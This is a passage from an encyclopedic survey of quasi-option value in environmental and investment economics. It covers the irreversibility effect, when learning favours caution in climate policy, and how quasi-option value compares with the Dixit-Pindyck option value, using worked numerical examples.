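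If both chances are 50 percent instead of 20, however, a planner who could learn only by waiting would leave the forest intact, while one who can also learn by clearing should clear a quarter of it. Attanasi and Montesano prove that a planner with both sources of news never preserves less than a planner with none, provided that clearing the whole forest adds no more to the chance of learning than waiting does. They also find that the extra value of learning from development rises with the chance of news that arrives without it. A planner who may learn the truth anyway has less reason to clear much of the forest to discover it.

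A pilot works only if the planner can keep it separate from everything else and see its results in time. Fisher and Krutilla doubted that either condition holds for some of the largest environmental risks. A planner cannot raise carbon dioxide in only one part of the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators, escape mainly after people scrap the equipment and its containers deteriorate. Damage to the ozone layer follows later, and skin cancers later still. When the results of such an experiment become clear, the harm may keep growing even if everyone stops the activity causing it.

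Fisher and Krutilla thought that such delays strengthened the argument for option value, but that follows only if the planner has another way to learn. If a pilot is uninformative and there is no research to wait for, the planner learns nothing by waiting. The delayed harm then belongs in the expected costs of development, where it may well be decisive. For carbon dioxide, they suggested that scientists might deduce the consequences from the basic physics of the atmosphere, which would weaken any argument for burning more fuel to find out.

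### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Economists also disagreed about whether quasi-option value was the same as the expected value of information, a standard concept in decision theory. The expected value of information is the value of the best plan with the information minus the value of the best plan without it, and is the most a planner should pay for the information. Jon Conrad equated the two in 1980, but Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that they are distinct. Quasi-option value is a conditional value of information, measuring what the information is worth to a planner who has not developed in the first period.

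In the forest example with independent learning, the value of information in the whole problem is 30, the gap between waiting for the news and developing without it, while quasi-option value is 40. As the mine's first-period yield rises from 0 to 40, the value of information falls from 40 to zero because the planner gains more by developing without the news, but quasi-option value stays at 40. The two are equal only when the planner would wait whether or not news was coming. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains that Conrad had implicitly assumed the planner would wait, which is why his numerical example seemed to confirm that the two values were the same.

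Hanemann describes quasi-option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information. *Option Value* shows that this is a lower bound when the choice is all or nothing, so quasi-option value is then never less than the value of information in the whole problem. The difference between the two matters when deciding how much to spend on research. Fisher and Hanemann accepted in their reply that independent learning usually costs money and that a planner should not pay more for it than it is worth. A planner who paid 35 for a study of the forest because quasi-option value was 40 would end up with 15, but could have had 20 by opening the mine at once.

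Fisher and Hanemann used partly hypothetical figures to calculate what the option value of the wild corn might have been before anyone found it. They gave preservation a 25 percent chance of any future benefit and development a 90 percent chance. The expected future benefits were $763 million from preservation and $3.1 billion from development. Option value was still $328 million, so a planner should have developed the land immediately only if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. A planner who ignored the prospect of new information would have developed if the current benefits of development were higher by any amount. The calculation assumes independent learning, which is reasonable for a plant that botanists found by searching.

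### When development can be partial

Hanemann warned that some of these conclusions change when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that benefits are proportional to area, which makes partial development never the best choice. Fisher and Krutilla described a simple way to relax this assumption, in which the planner divides the land into parcels, ranks them by how suitable they are for development, and applies the all-or-nothing test to each. If the value of one parcel doesn't depend on what happens to the others, the prospect of independent news reduces the share of the land that the planner should develop first. Fisher and Krutilla thought it plausible to divide a large area this way but were less confident that the parcels would be independent. Parcels whose trees together hold back floods, for example, clearly are not.

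Suppose the ore is closer to the surface in some parts of the forest than in others. Clearing the best 1 percent of the land yields $0.6 million in the first period, and the yield falls steadily to nothing for the worst 1 percent. Later payoffs are the same as before. A planner who expects no news clears all the land, for an expected payoff of $40 million, while one who expects news clears only the best third, for an expected payoff of about $53 million.

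With all-or-nothing development, $40 million was both the shadow tax on development and the value of the news to a planner who had waited. When the planner can clear part of the forest, the right tax is still $0.4 million for each 1 percent, which is the expected loss from clearing it before the news arrives. But the news is worth only about $27 million to a planner who has already cleared a third of the land, and its value in the whole problem is about $13 million. All three figures are correct, so an analyst who reports the forest's quasi-option value has to say which one it is.

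Hanemann had concluded earlier that quasi-option value was therefore not well defined when development could be partial. Graham-Tomasi replied that two concepts can both be useful even if they coincide only in a special case. He proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the difference in total benefits. The new name did not catch on, and by 1993 Graham-Tomasi himself was using "quasi-option value" for the tax. A more serious difficulty, which Hanemann had also noticed by 1982, is that when development can be partial, expecting new information does not always reduce how much a planner should develop at first, even if learning is independent of development.

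### What both sides accepted

Both sides accepted that quasi-option value is an output of decision analysis, not an input to it. Freeman had made the point first, adding that an analyst could not estimate the value separately. In 1989 Fisher and Hanemann did suggest one way to measure it directly, which was to ask how much the planner would pay to learn about future benefits before the later decision, assuming the land stays undeveloped until then. They admitted that this was complex and suitable only for a sophisticated decision-maker. To answer well, a planner would have to do much of the same analysis mentally.

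Dependent learning is another reason not to treat quasi-option value as a separate benefit. Suppose an analyst takes the forest's quasi-option value of 40 from an earlier study and adds it to the benefits of preservation, without checking how the planner would get the information. Preservation now seems to be worth 50 and development 20, so the planner leaves the forest alone. If only clearing can reveal the truth, the planner learns nothing and has chosen a plan worth 10 when a 10 percent pilot might have been worth 47.

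## When learning does not favour caution: general conditions and climate policy from 1980

The 1974 proofs dealt with all-or-nothing choices, or with benefits that rose in proportion to the area developed. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein studied a more general problem, in which a planner chooses how much to do, learns something and then chooses again. He found a condition under which the prospect of better information reduces the first-period action. Under the opposite condition it increases the action, and many problems satisfy neither. The irreversibility effect therefore does not always hold. Climate policy became the main application of this work, because greenhouse gases and the equipment people install to avoid emitting them both last for decades.

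### What counts as better information

Epstein used a definition from the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is better than another if every planner, whatever their aims and options, expects to do at least as well with it. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, give an equivalent test, in which the worse source is the better one with random noise added. For example, a survey of the forest that is right 60 percent of the time is exactly as useful as one that is right 80 percent of the time but whose report a clerk reverses at random one time in three. The definition leaves some pairs of sources unranked, because some planners will prefer a study that settles how rich the ore is and others will prefer one that settles the flood risk.

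Better information also spreads out the planner's later beliefs without changing their average. Before any survey, the planner gives the mine a 50 percent chance of turning out well. That chance becomes 40 or 60 percent after the 60 percent survey, 20 or 80 percent after the 80 percent survey, and zero or 100 percent after perfect news. In each case the two possibilities are equally likely, so they average 50 percent.

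### Epstein's condition

In the forest, clearing now instead of waiting adds

b + min(0, E[X])

to the planner's payoff, where b is the first-period yield, X is the later payoff, and the planner calculates E[X] with whatever beliefs they hold in the second period. If they then expect a gain, they would have cleared the forest anyway and lose nothing by having done it early. If they expect a loss, they are stuck with it.

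With the earlier payoffs of 100 and minus 80, and a yield of 10, this sum is 10 for a planner whose beliefs stay at 50 percent. With perfect news it is equally likely to be 10 or minus 70, which averages minus 30. Plotted against the chance of a good outcome, the sum rises in a straight line and then goes flat, so the graph is concave (it bends downwards). More informative news spreads out the planner's beliefs, which lowers the average height of a concave graph and so makes clearing now less attractive. The same spread would raise the average height of a convex graph, which bends upwards.

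Epstein's condition applies the same reasoning to any first-period action. Let j(a, p) be the best expected payoff for a planner who chose amount a in the first period and now holds beliefs p. The slope ∂j/∂a is the rate at which this payoff changes with a. Better information always lowers the best first-period amount if the slope is concave in p, and always raises it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, some improvements in information lower the amount and others raise it.

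Mäler uses the condition to extend the 1974 results to partial development. These results still hold if total benefits are the sum of a first-period part and a second-period part, each with diminishing returns. Early development then affects the later period only by limiting what the planner can choose. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont had pointed out in 1984 that the effect can reverse when the first decision also changes later welfare directly.

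Clearing a forest makes later news useless, whereas building a factory makes it more useful, so the prospect of news can favour building a bigger factory. Epstein considered a firm that installs its capital before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If output rises with the square root of the labour employed, the best profit from a given plant is proportional to the square of the price. When the price is equally likely to be 1 or 3, a firm that has to hire before learning it plans for a price of 2 and expects a profit proportional to 4. A firm that learns the price first expects the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. The news makes every unit of capital worth 25 percent more, so a firm that expects it should build a bigger plant, even though it cannot shrink the plant later.

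### Prudence and risk aversion

Pollution that accumulates is another case in which today's decision changes later welfare directly. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, model a good that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic. They offer the result as an economic reading of the precautionary principle, the legal rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off protective measures. What people enjoy in the second period, after the damage, is

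s = c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, δ is the share of the first period's pollution that remains, and x is the damage per unit of accumulated pollution. The planner learns about x between the two periods.

The prospect of learning has two opposite effects on c₁. A planner who will know more can choose c₂ better, and expecting to be better off later is a reason to consume more now. But c₂ will also vary more, because it will depend on the news, and a prudent planner responds to an uncertain future by saving, which in this model means polluting less. Let v be the satisfaction from second-period consumption. Absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone save. Gollier and colleagues show that learning reduces early consumption only if prudence is more than twice risk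 aversion.

The familiar case of constant relative risk aversion shows why. Suppose people also have wealth w from other sources, and v(s) = (w + s)^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. First-period pollution then acts like a loss of wealth of δc₁, and the best expected satisfaction in the second period is

(w − δc₁)^(1 − γ) φ(p)

The factor φ(p) depends only on the planner's beliefs. It is convex, because it is the best of several plans and the payoff from each plan is a straight line in the probabilities. The slope with respect to c₁ is

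−δ(1 − γ)(w − δc₁)^(−γ) φ(p)

If γ is below 1, the factor multiplying the convex function φ(p) is negative, so the product is concave. By Epstein's condition, better information then lowers early consumption. If γ is above 1, the factor is positive and better information raises early consumption. If γ is exactly 1, v is logarithmic and information has no effect. The rule about prudence gives the same result, since A is γ/(w + s) and P is (γ + 1)/(w + s), so P is more than 2A only when γ is below 1.

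So far the planner could choose any c₂, including a negative one that would remove pollution. Gollier and colleagues also solved a numerical example in which c₂ could not fall below zero, which makes pollution irreversible in the model. With γ at one-half, the best information they considered cut early consumption from 10 to less than 2, and by more than half even without the limit on c₂. With logarithmic satisfaction, learning reduced early consumption only once the news was accurate enough for the limit to matter. With γ at 2, the two forces opposed each other. A small improvement in the news reduced early consumption at one level of accuracy and increased it at a higher one.

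Whether learning favours caution in this model therefore depends heavily on γ, and Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100. Explaining why shares have earned so much more than bonds would take a value of around 30, far above the threshold. They also suggest that learning had little effect in several early climate models because the modellers assumed logarithmic utility and no limit that would ever bind.

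Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion. But when the planner chooses an amount whose effects accumulate, attitudes to risk help determine whether the prospect of new information raises or lowers that amount. Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis, because effects like these can outweigh the irreversibility effect.

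### Why there is no simple rule

Salanié and Treich proved that the effect of better information has a consistent sign only if the second-period choice can be re-expressed so that its best value does not depend on the first-period choice. Problems in which payoffs are proportional to the unknown quantity meet this condition, as do those of Gollier and colleagues when v belongs to a family that includes constant relative risk aversion. Most payoff functions do not meet it, and Salanié and Treich conclude that the effect is usually ambiguous.

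In the cases with a definite answer, they found that learning favours first-period actions that increase the loss from later mistakes. A planner who expects to be well informed also expects to make fewer mistakes, and so can accept a larger loss from each one. Building a large factory is such an action, because hiring the wrong number of workers costs more in a large plant than in a small one. A large plant is hardly more flexible than a small one, so this result differs from what economists had usually said, that learning favours flexible choices.

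The classic result also depends on treating irreversibility as absolute. In the 1974 models, going forward is free but going back is impossible. Salanié and Treich replaced this barrier with adjustment costs that rise smoothly, and found that the sign of the irreversibility effect then depends on how the curvature of those costs changes, even for a risk-neutral planner. Mäler had argued that smooth restoration costs would preserve the effect, but this more general analysis shows that they do so only if the costs have a certain shape.

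Mäler also considered a fixed cost for each unit restored, and found that learning reduces a large first-period action and increases a small one. A version of the forest example shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner can restore the forest for 30, the mine yields 25 in the first period, and the chance of the bad outcome is now 80 percent.

| Plan | No news | Perfect news |
|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 25 − 30 = −5 | 25 + 0.2(100) − 0.8(30) = 21 |
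| Wait | 0 | 0.2(100) = 20 |

If no news is expected, a planner who had cleared the forest would restore it, since the mine's average later payoff is minus 44. The first-period yield almost covers the cost of restoration, but clearing would still lose 5, so the planner leaves the forest alone. The planner should clear it if news is coming, because the one in five chance of learning that restoration is unnecessary makes clearing worthwhile on average.

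### When failing to act is irreversible

In pollution policy, doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann studied this case in 1986, using lakes as the example. Nutrients from sewage feed algae. When an authority diverts the sewage, the algae do not decline along the path by which they grew, because they hold the nutrients and recycle them as they die and sink. Trout take even longer to recover, and may never return if another species has replaced them.

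In Fisher and Hanemann's model, an authority decides in each of three periods whether to control pollution. They call a period critical if, once the authority fails to act in it, no later information could make control worthwhile. The relevant irreversibility is that of the policy, and it depends on economics as well as biology. Pollution might kill off the trout without making a period critical if nobody valued them much. A steel mill on the shore might be physically convertible into a clean bowling alley, but the period in which the authority permits the mill would still be critical if conversion could never be worth the money.

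Let 1 stand for controlling pollution now and 0 for not doing so. V_L is the expected value of each choice to an authority that will learn and respond, and V_0 is its value to one that ignores future learning. The correction to an ordinary appraisal is

[V_L(1) − V_0(1)] − [V_L(0) − V_0(0)]

Each bracket is the value of later information after one of the two choices. Neither value can be negative, but the correction is the difference between them, so it can be. In the original forest example, with preservation as choice 1, the correction was plus 40. In the version with restoration at 30 and an 80 percent chance of the bad outcome, the information is worth 20 to a planner who preserved the forest and 26 to one who cleared it, so the correction is minus 6.

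Consider two lakes whose trout will prove to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances. The authority will learn which before the second period. In the first lake, the trout survive only if the authority treats the sewage now, at a cost of $20 million, and again next period, for $40 million. If it treats the sewage now, its expected second-period gain is $30 million when it can respond to the news and $10 million when it must decide without it. The news is therefore worth $20 million after treatment, but nothing without treatment, because the trout will be gone. The correction is plus $20 million, which turns an expected net loss of $10 million from treatment into an expected gain of $10 million.

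The trout in the second lake can survive one more period of pollution. A treatment plant costs $40 million to build in either period and nothing to run, and building it now adds $5 million in benefits from cleaner water in the meantime. Building now is worth $15 million with or without news, since an authority that already has the plant will use it. Waiting is worth $10 million without news and $30 million with it. The correction is minus $20 million, so the authority should wait if it expects news.

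Fisher and Hanemann prove that learning strengthens the case for control in a critical period. If the irreversible harm arrives only after a delay, as in the second lake, learning can strengthen or weaken that case. When the harm is temporary, the direction of the effect is certain only in special cases, such as when the lake makes a completely fresh start in the third period. They expect information to be worth more after control than after inaction in most real cases, but describe this as an intuition that case studies would have to test.

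### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that its concentration can be treated as only rising over a human generation. A planner who emits too much may therefore be unable to return to a safer level. But a planner who replaces power stations and factories early, then learns that warming does little harm, cannot recover the money. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the conflict between these two risks, the first of which is a reason to emit less and the second a reason to invest less in pollution control.

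Kolstad concluded in 1994 that, leaving aside catastrophes, sunk capital has a larger effect than irreversible climate change (quoted in Ha-Duong, 1998, *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*). His numerical work used a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with uncertain damage. In a companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, he suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

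Environmental irreversibility had little effect in such models because it meant only that emissions could not fall below zero. This limit matters only if bad news would make the planner want negative emissions, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely. A planner who had emitted too much would usually respond by cutting later emissions sharply, which is expensive but possible. Sunk capital, by contrast, constrains the planner as soon as the news is good enough that they would rather have less of it.

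Alistair Ulph and David Ulph reached a similar conclusion in 1997 using a model without sunk capital. In their model, emissions bring benefits in each of two periods, and the damage depends on the total. Suppose the marginal benefit in each period falls by 1 with each unit emitted, from 60 to zero, so a country would emit 60 units per period if emissions were harmless. The marginal damage is x times total emissions, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A planner who will never learn x treats it as 1 and emits 20 units in each period. A planner who will learn x before the second period emits 30 units in the first, then another 60 if x is 0 and none if x is 2. Being able to stop if x is 2 lowers the expected damage from early emissions, so the planner emits more in the first period.

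A rare catastrophe does not necessarily reverse this. Let x be 8 with a probability of one in eight, and zero otherwise, so that the average is still 1. A planner who will learn x emits 30 units first, as before. After bad news, however, they would like to remove gas from the air. If they could do so, at costs that kept rising along the same line, they would emit 48 units first. Irreversibility therefore reduces early emissions by 18 units, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have expected, but the planner who expects to learn still emits 10 units more than the one who does not.

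Ulph and Ulph also adapted an empirical model of global warming and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information made it optimal to abate less now. However, the theoretical result depends on the form of the benefit and damage functions. Salanié and Treich confirm it for the quadratic functions that Ulph and Ulph used, but show that suitable square-root functions reverse it.

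In 2000 and 2002, Robert Pindyck modelled climate policy as an investment that society can make at any time. Adopting the policy has a sunk cost and lowers emissions from then on. In the 2000 model, the damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and greater uncertainty about it leads society to wait longer. The 2002 model makes the growth of the pollution stock unpredictable too, with the same effect. The sunk cost outweighs the pollution added by waiting because adoption commits society to the full cost at once, while a short delay adds only a little pollution. This disadvantage would be much smaller for a policy that society could tighten in small steps.

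Ha-Duong applied Fisher and Hanemann's formula directly. His planner chooses between cutting emissions early and staying close to business as usual until 2020, then learns how harmful warming is and decides whether to hold carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10 percent chance that damage will be 7.8 times as high as in the other case. The central case assumes a 4 percent discount rate and an economy that takes about 50 years to change its energy system. These are some of his results, in percent of gross world product in 1990:

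| Case | Value of news after early cuts | Value of news after delay | Option value of early cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.89 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| Energy system changes in 20 years | 2.82 | 3.12 | −0.30 |
| Energy system changes in 200 years | 2.94 | 2.31 | 0.63 |
| Discount rate of 5 percent | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent | 0.00 | 9.35 | −9.35 |

Option value was positive in six of the ten cases Ha-Duong examined. In the central case, it was worth about $50 billion and reduced the apparent cost of cutting emissions early from 0.51 to 0.26 percent of gross world product. Environmental irreversibility dominated in those six cases because a planner who had delayed would find the lower ceiling so expensive to meet that news of severe damage would be less useful. This was especially true when the energy system changed slowly. Long-lived capital is usually a reason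 to delay abatement, but here it also makes delay harder to correct.

Early cuts can be the better policy even when their option value is negative. At a 3 percent discount rate, future damage weighs so heavily that a planner who has made early cuts will choose the lower ceiling whatever they later learn, so the information is worthless to them. It is still valuable to a planner who delayed. The option value of early cuts is therefore strongly negative, yet early cuts remain the better choice by about 4 percent of gross world product. In all ten cases option value favoured the policy that looked worse without learning, but it was never large enough to change the decision. Ha-Duong attributes this partly to having allowed only two near-term policies. With a continuous choice, the same values could have changed how much to cut.

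### Learning and tipping points in recent work

The climate may have tipping points, beyond which warming sets off changes that people cannot stop. If so, whether waiting for better information is worthwhile depends partly on how likely that information is to arrive before warming reaches a tipping point.

To illustrate with the second lake, suppose the trout may now die out during the first period if the authority waits. Building the plant at once is still worth $15 million. If news is certain to arrive by the second period, waiting is worth $30 million multiplied by the chance that the trout survive, so the authority should wait unless the risk of losing them exceeds 50 percent. If the news has only an even chance of arriving in time, the highest acceptable risk falls to 25 percent. If that chance is one in four or less, the authority gains nothing by waiting, even if the trout are certain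 to survive.

How fast scientists will learn depends on what they are trying to measure. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) examines what they could learn from future measurements of air temperature and ocean heat. The prospects differ sharply between equilibrium warming, reached once the planet has fully adjusted, and transient warming, which occurs while it is still adjusting. The remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before passing a temperature limit, depends on transient warming, and learning should matter more for policies built around that budget, according to the study. The analysis assumes the climate's feedbacks stay the same as the planet warms. If they change, learning will probably be slower.

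Higher emissions would make the climate signal clearer sooner, which is a form of dependent learning. Ha-Duong thought this was a poor reason to emit more. Even the strictest cuts under discussion in the 1990s would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2020 by only 12 parts per million, compared with a rise of about 120 since pre-industrial times. People would also learn about the cost of clean technology from early abatement, so dependent learning could favour either policy.

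Some recent arguments for fast cuts do not rely on learning. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across many versions of the climate and the economy and selects the one with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between its result and the best possible result. That policy cuts emissions more quickly, which supports early action as protection against being wrong. The analysis leaves out learning and later policy changes, so it does not estimate quasi-option value. Adding learning could strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

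Learning about a tipping point also requires noticing when it has been passed. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Guillouet and Martimort (2019) study a planner who does not know where the tipping point lies. Passing it makes an irreversible catastrophe more likely but does not cause one immediately. If the planner knows at once that they have passed it, they will still want to follow the plan that was best at the start. Guillouet and Martimort treat the case in which the planner cannot tell as a deeper form of uncertainty. Such a planner could still be waiting for a warning when it is too late for one to be useful.

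## Real options and the comparison with quasi-option value, 1983 to 2014

Robert Pindyck's climate models grew out of his earlier work on business investment. Economists in that field had faced the same problem as Arrow, Fisher and Henry, but with factories instead of dams. A firm that builds a specialised factory can rarely sell it for much if demand for its product falls, whereas a firm that waits can still decide not to build. Economists now call the opportunity to make such an investment a real option, by analogy with financial options on shares.

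### Bad news and the decision to wait

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, used the idea to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. According to the paper, which was published in a journal in 1983, a firm should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the forest example, the planner should wait, because delay costs the first-period yield of 10, while an even chance of a mistake that costs 80 gives an expected loss of 40.

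The good outcome does not appear in this rule. If the rich mine would earn 1,000 instead of 100, the net present value of opening it now would rise from 20 to 470, but waiting would be worth 500. A planner who waits can still open the rich mine later and loses only the first period's yield, so how rich the mine might be does not affect the timing. Maoz credits Bernanke with this result and calls it the "Bad News Principle".

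Bernanke's main example is a country that imports energy from exporters who have just formed a cartel. Nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which are best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which are best if it survives. They may build neither, even though they are indifferent to risk and either machine would always earn something, while idle money earns nothing. Waiting loses them one period's output, while choosing the wrong machine lowers output in every later period. Suppose they value next period's output at 90 percent of this period's and give the cartel an even chance of surviving. Investment then stops if, whether or not the cartel survives, the wrong machine would produce less than about 82 percent as much as the right one. When the cartel's future becomes clearer, investors spend everything they have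 saved up, and the economy booms.

Uncertainty has this effect only if it is likely to be resolved soon. Bernanke also recognised that firms sometimes learn by investing, which can be a reason to invest sooner.

### A factory as a call option

A call option on a share is the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. The holder can use an American call at any time until it expires, but a European call only on the day it expires. Bernanke compared the right to build a factory to an American call. The construction cost is like the fixed price, the finished factory is like the share, and the profits a firm misses while it waits are like the dividends an option holder misses by not yet owning the share.

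A firm that invests therefore gives up an option as well as money. Pindyck (1986), in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice and the Value of the Firm*, describes investing as "killing" that option and counts its value as part of the project's cost. Pindyck surveyed the field in 1991, and in 1994 he and Avinash Dixit published the standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

Their best-known example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent, so an income of $300 a year starting in a year's time is worth $3,000 today. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works out what the firm can expect from each plan:

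| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Build now (A) | 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 | $600 |
| Wait, no news (W_0) | (2,200 − 1,600) / 1.1 | $545 |
| Wait, with news (W_L) | ½ × (3,300 − 1,600) / 1.1 | $773 |

The factory passes the NPV rule, but the firm does better by waiting and building only if the price rises. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the highest expected NPV for a firm that can build now or later, minus the highest for a firm that must build now or never. In this example it is $773 minus $600, or $173. A firm that can wait does as well with a construction cost of $1,980 as a firm that must decide now does with a cost of $1,600.

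Quasi-option value is $773 minus $545, or about $227. The two measures differ by $55, the cost of delaying if the firm learned nothing new. It would lose $200 of revenue but save about $145 by paying for construction a year later.

### How much a project should be worth before a firm invests

In the widget example, the uncertainty is resolved all at once, but for most firms it never ends. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982, published in a journal in 1986), McDonald and Siegel worked out when to invest in a project whose value changes continually. They opened with an environmental case, a canal through Everglades National Park, and cited Krutilla and Henry. They pointed out that building the canal this year and building it next year are mutually exclusive projects, so a positive NPV is not enough to justify building it this year.

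The solution uses these symbols:

- V is the present value of the finished project, and I is what it costs to build.
- σ is the volatility of V, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change.
- r is the interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the income the finished project would earn each year as a share of V. The firm misses this income while it waits.

V changes at random from moment to moment, and each percentage change is independent of the last. If investors are indifferent to risk, V grows on average at the rate r − δ. The firm's plan is to invest when V first reaches some threshold V*. It will then gain V* − I, but at a date it cannot predict. A dollar payable on that date is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β is a number that depends on r, δ and σ. The opportunity is therefore worth

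(V* − I)(V/V*)^β

A higher threshold means a larger gain but a longer wait. The best compromise is

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

If volatility is 20 percent and the interest and payout rates are both 4 percent, σ² is 0.04 and 2r/σ² is 2. The term in r − δ disappears, so β is ½ + √2.25, which is 2. V* is then 2I, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

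Suppose such a project costs $100 million and is now worth the same amount. Its NPV is zero, but the right to build it later is worth $25 million if the firm plans to invest when the project's value reaches $200 million. The value of this right is not very sensitive to the exact threshold. It would still be about $22 million if the firm planned to invest at $150 million or at $300 million, but a firm that invested at $100 million would gain nothing.

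McDonald and Siegel noted that 20 percent was about the volatility of the stock market, so the example is not extreme. The threshold is nevertheless sensitive to all the assumptions:

| Volatility | Interest rate | Payout rate | Threshold as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 40% | 4% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2% | 3.4 |

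Greater volatility makes large gains and large losses more likely. The firm benefits from the gains and can avoid the losses by not investing, so it should wait for a higher value. A high payout rate makes waiting expensive. The firm would never invest at a payout rate of zero, because it would miss nothing by keeping the option. But if investors dislike risk, greater volatility can raise the return they require on a project whose value moves with the stock market. McDonald and Siegel found that this can make the option less valuable.

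Pindyck applied the method to the size of a factory, treating each unit of capacity as a separate option. Greater volatility makes a unit of capacity more valuable, because the firm can leave it idle when demand is low. But it raises the value of the option to add that unit by even more, so the firm should build less. In Pindyck's example, interest and payout rates are 5 percent and the firm already has one unit of capacity. If the firm knows demand will stay constant, it should add more capacity when an index of demand passes 1.5. With volatility of 20 percent it should wait until the index reaches 2.45, and with 40 percent until 3.44. At volatilities of 20 percent or more, over half of the firm's value comes from its options to expand.

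### Fisher's claim that the two option values are the same

In a 1997 working paper, published in 2000, Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and quasi-option value were equivalent. If so, environmental economists could have borrowed freely from the much larger literature on investment. When never developing is worth zero, as in the forest example, the definitions are

Dixit-Pindyck option value = max(A, W_L) − max(A, 0)

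QOV = W_L − W_0

Fisher replaced the zero with W_0, on the grounds that a planner who leaves the land alone now may still develop it later. This gave him

max(A, W_L) − max(A, W_0)

He then said that the other terms in the two halves were identical and would "vanish" when subtracted, leaving W_L − W_0. They vanish only if waiting is the better choice in both halves. In the forest example, A is 20, W_L is 50 and W_0 is 10. The first maximum is the value of waiting, 50, and the second is the value of developing now, 20. The difference is 30, but quasi-option value is 40.

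The theory matters most in this case, where the NPV rule favours acting now and the prospect of news favours waiting. Fisher's expression before the cancellation is the value of information in the whole problem. Hanemann had already distinguished that value from quasi-option value in 1989, and had also noted that quasi-option value differed from the option value in Bernanke's article.

Replacing the zero with W_0 made no difference in the forest example, where A is larger than both. It matters if developing now is worth less than committing today to develop later. The next table shows the two values and the simple option value (SOV) for different first-period yields from the mine. A negative yield means the mine loses money at first.

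| First-period yield | NPV | QOV | SOV | Dixit-Pindyck option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | 40 | 10 | 50 | Wait |
| −5 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 45 | Wait |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| 35 | 45 | 40 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| 45 | 55 | 40 | 10 | 0 | Develop now |

When the yield is −5, the Dixit-Pindyck option value exceeds quasi-option value by 5, because waiting avoids the first period's loss. The planner could avoid that loss without learning anything, so Fisher was also wrong to write that nothing would be gained by postponing a decision unless the planner expected to learn. Hanemann's claim that quasi-option value is never less than the value of information still holds in this case, because the best plan without news is to wait and develop later, which is worth 10, making the value of information 40. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* wrongly treats such cases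 as a counterexample to his claim.

Mensink and Requate corrected the proof in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005). They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is W_0 − A. The postponement value is 40 − 10 = 30 with a yield of 10, and 227 − 55, or about 173, for the widget factory. According to *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Fisher conceded in a reply the same year that the Dixit-Pindyck value and quasi-option value were equal only in special cases.

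In *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) partly defended Fisher. They argued that he may have assumed the planner would wait with or without news, in which case his subtraction is correct, and they criticised Mensink and Requate for leaving out that case. Their defence covers only planners who would have waited even without news, and it still requires replacing Dixit and Pindyck's zero with W_0.

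Mensink and Requate's formula has limits of its own. It assumes that waiting is best when news is coming and that developing now is better than never developing. With a yield of 45 it gives minus 5, although the right to wait cannot be worth less than zero to a planner who is free to ignore it. Traeger derived a relation in 2013 that covers every case and amounts to

Dixit-Pindyck option value = max(0, QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0))

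The two measures are equal if, for example, the project has no positive expected value either now or later, so that only good news could justify it. Traeger gives the example of a project that costs 1 and will be worth either 2 or nothing, with equal chances. If the widget factory cost $2,200 to build instead of $1,600, both values would be $500.

### Which value to use

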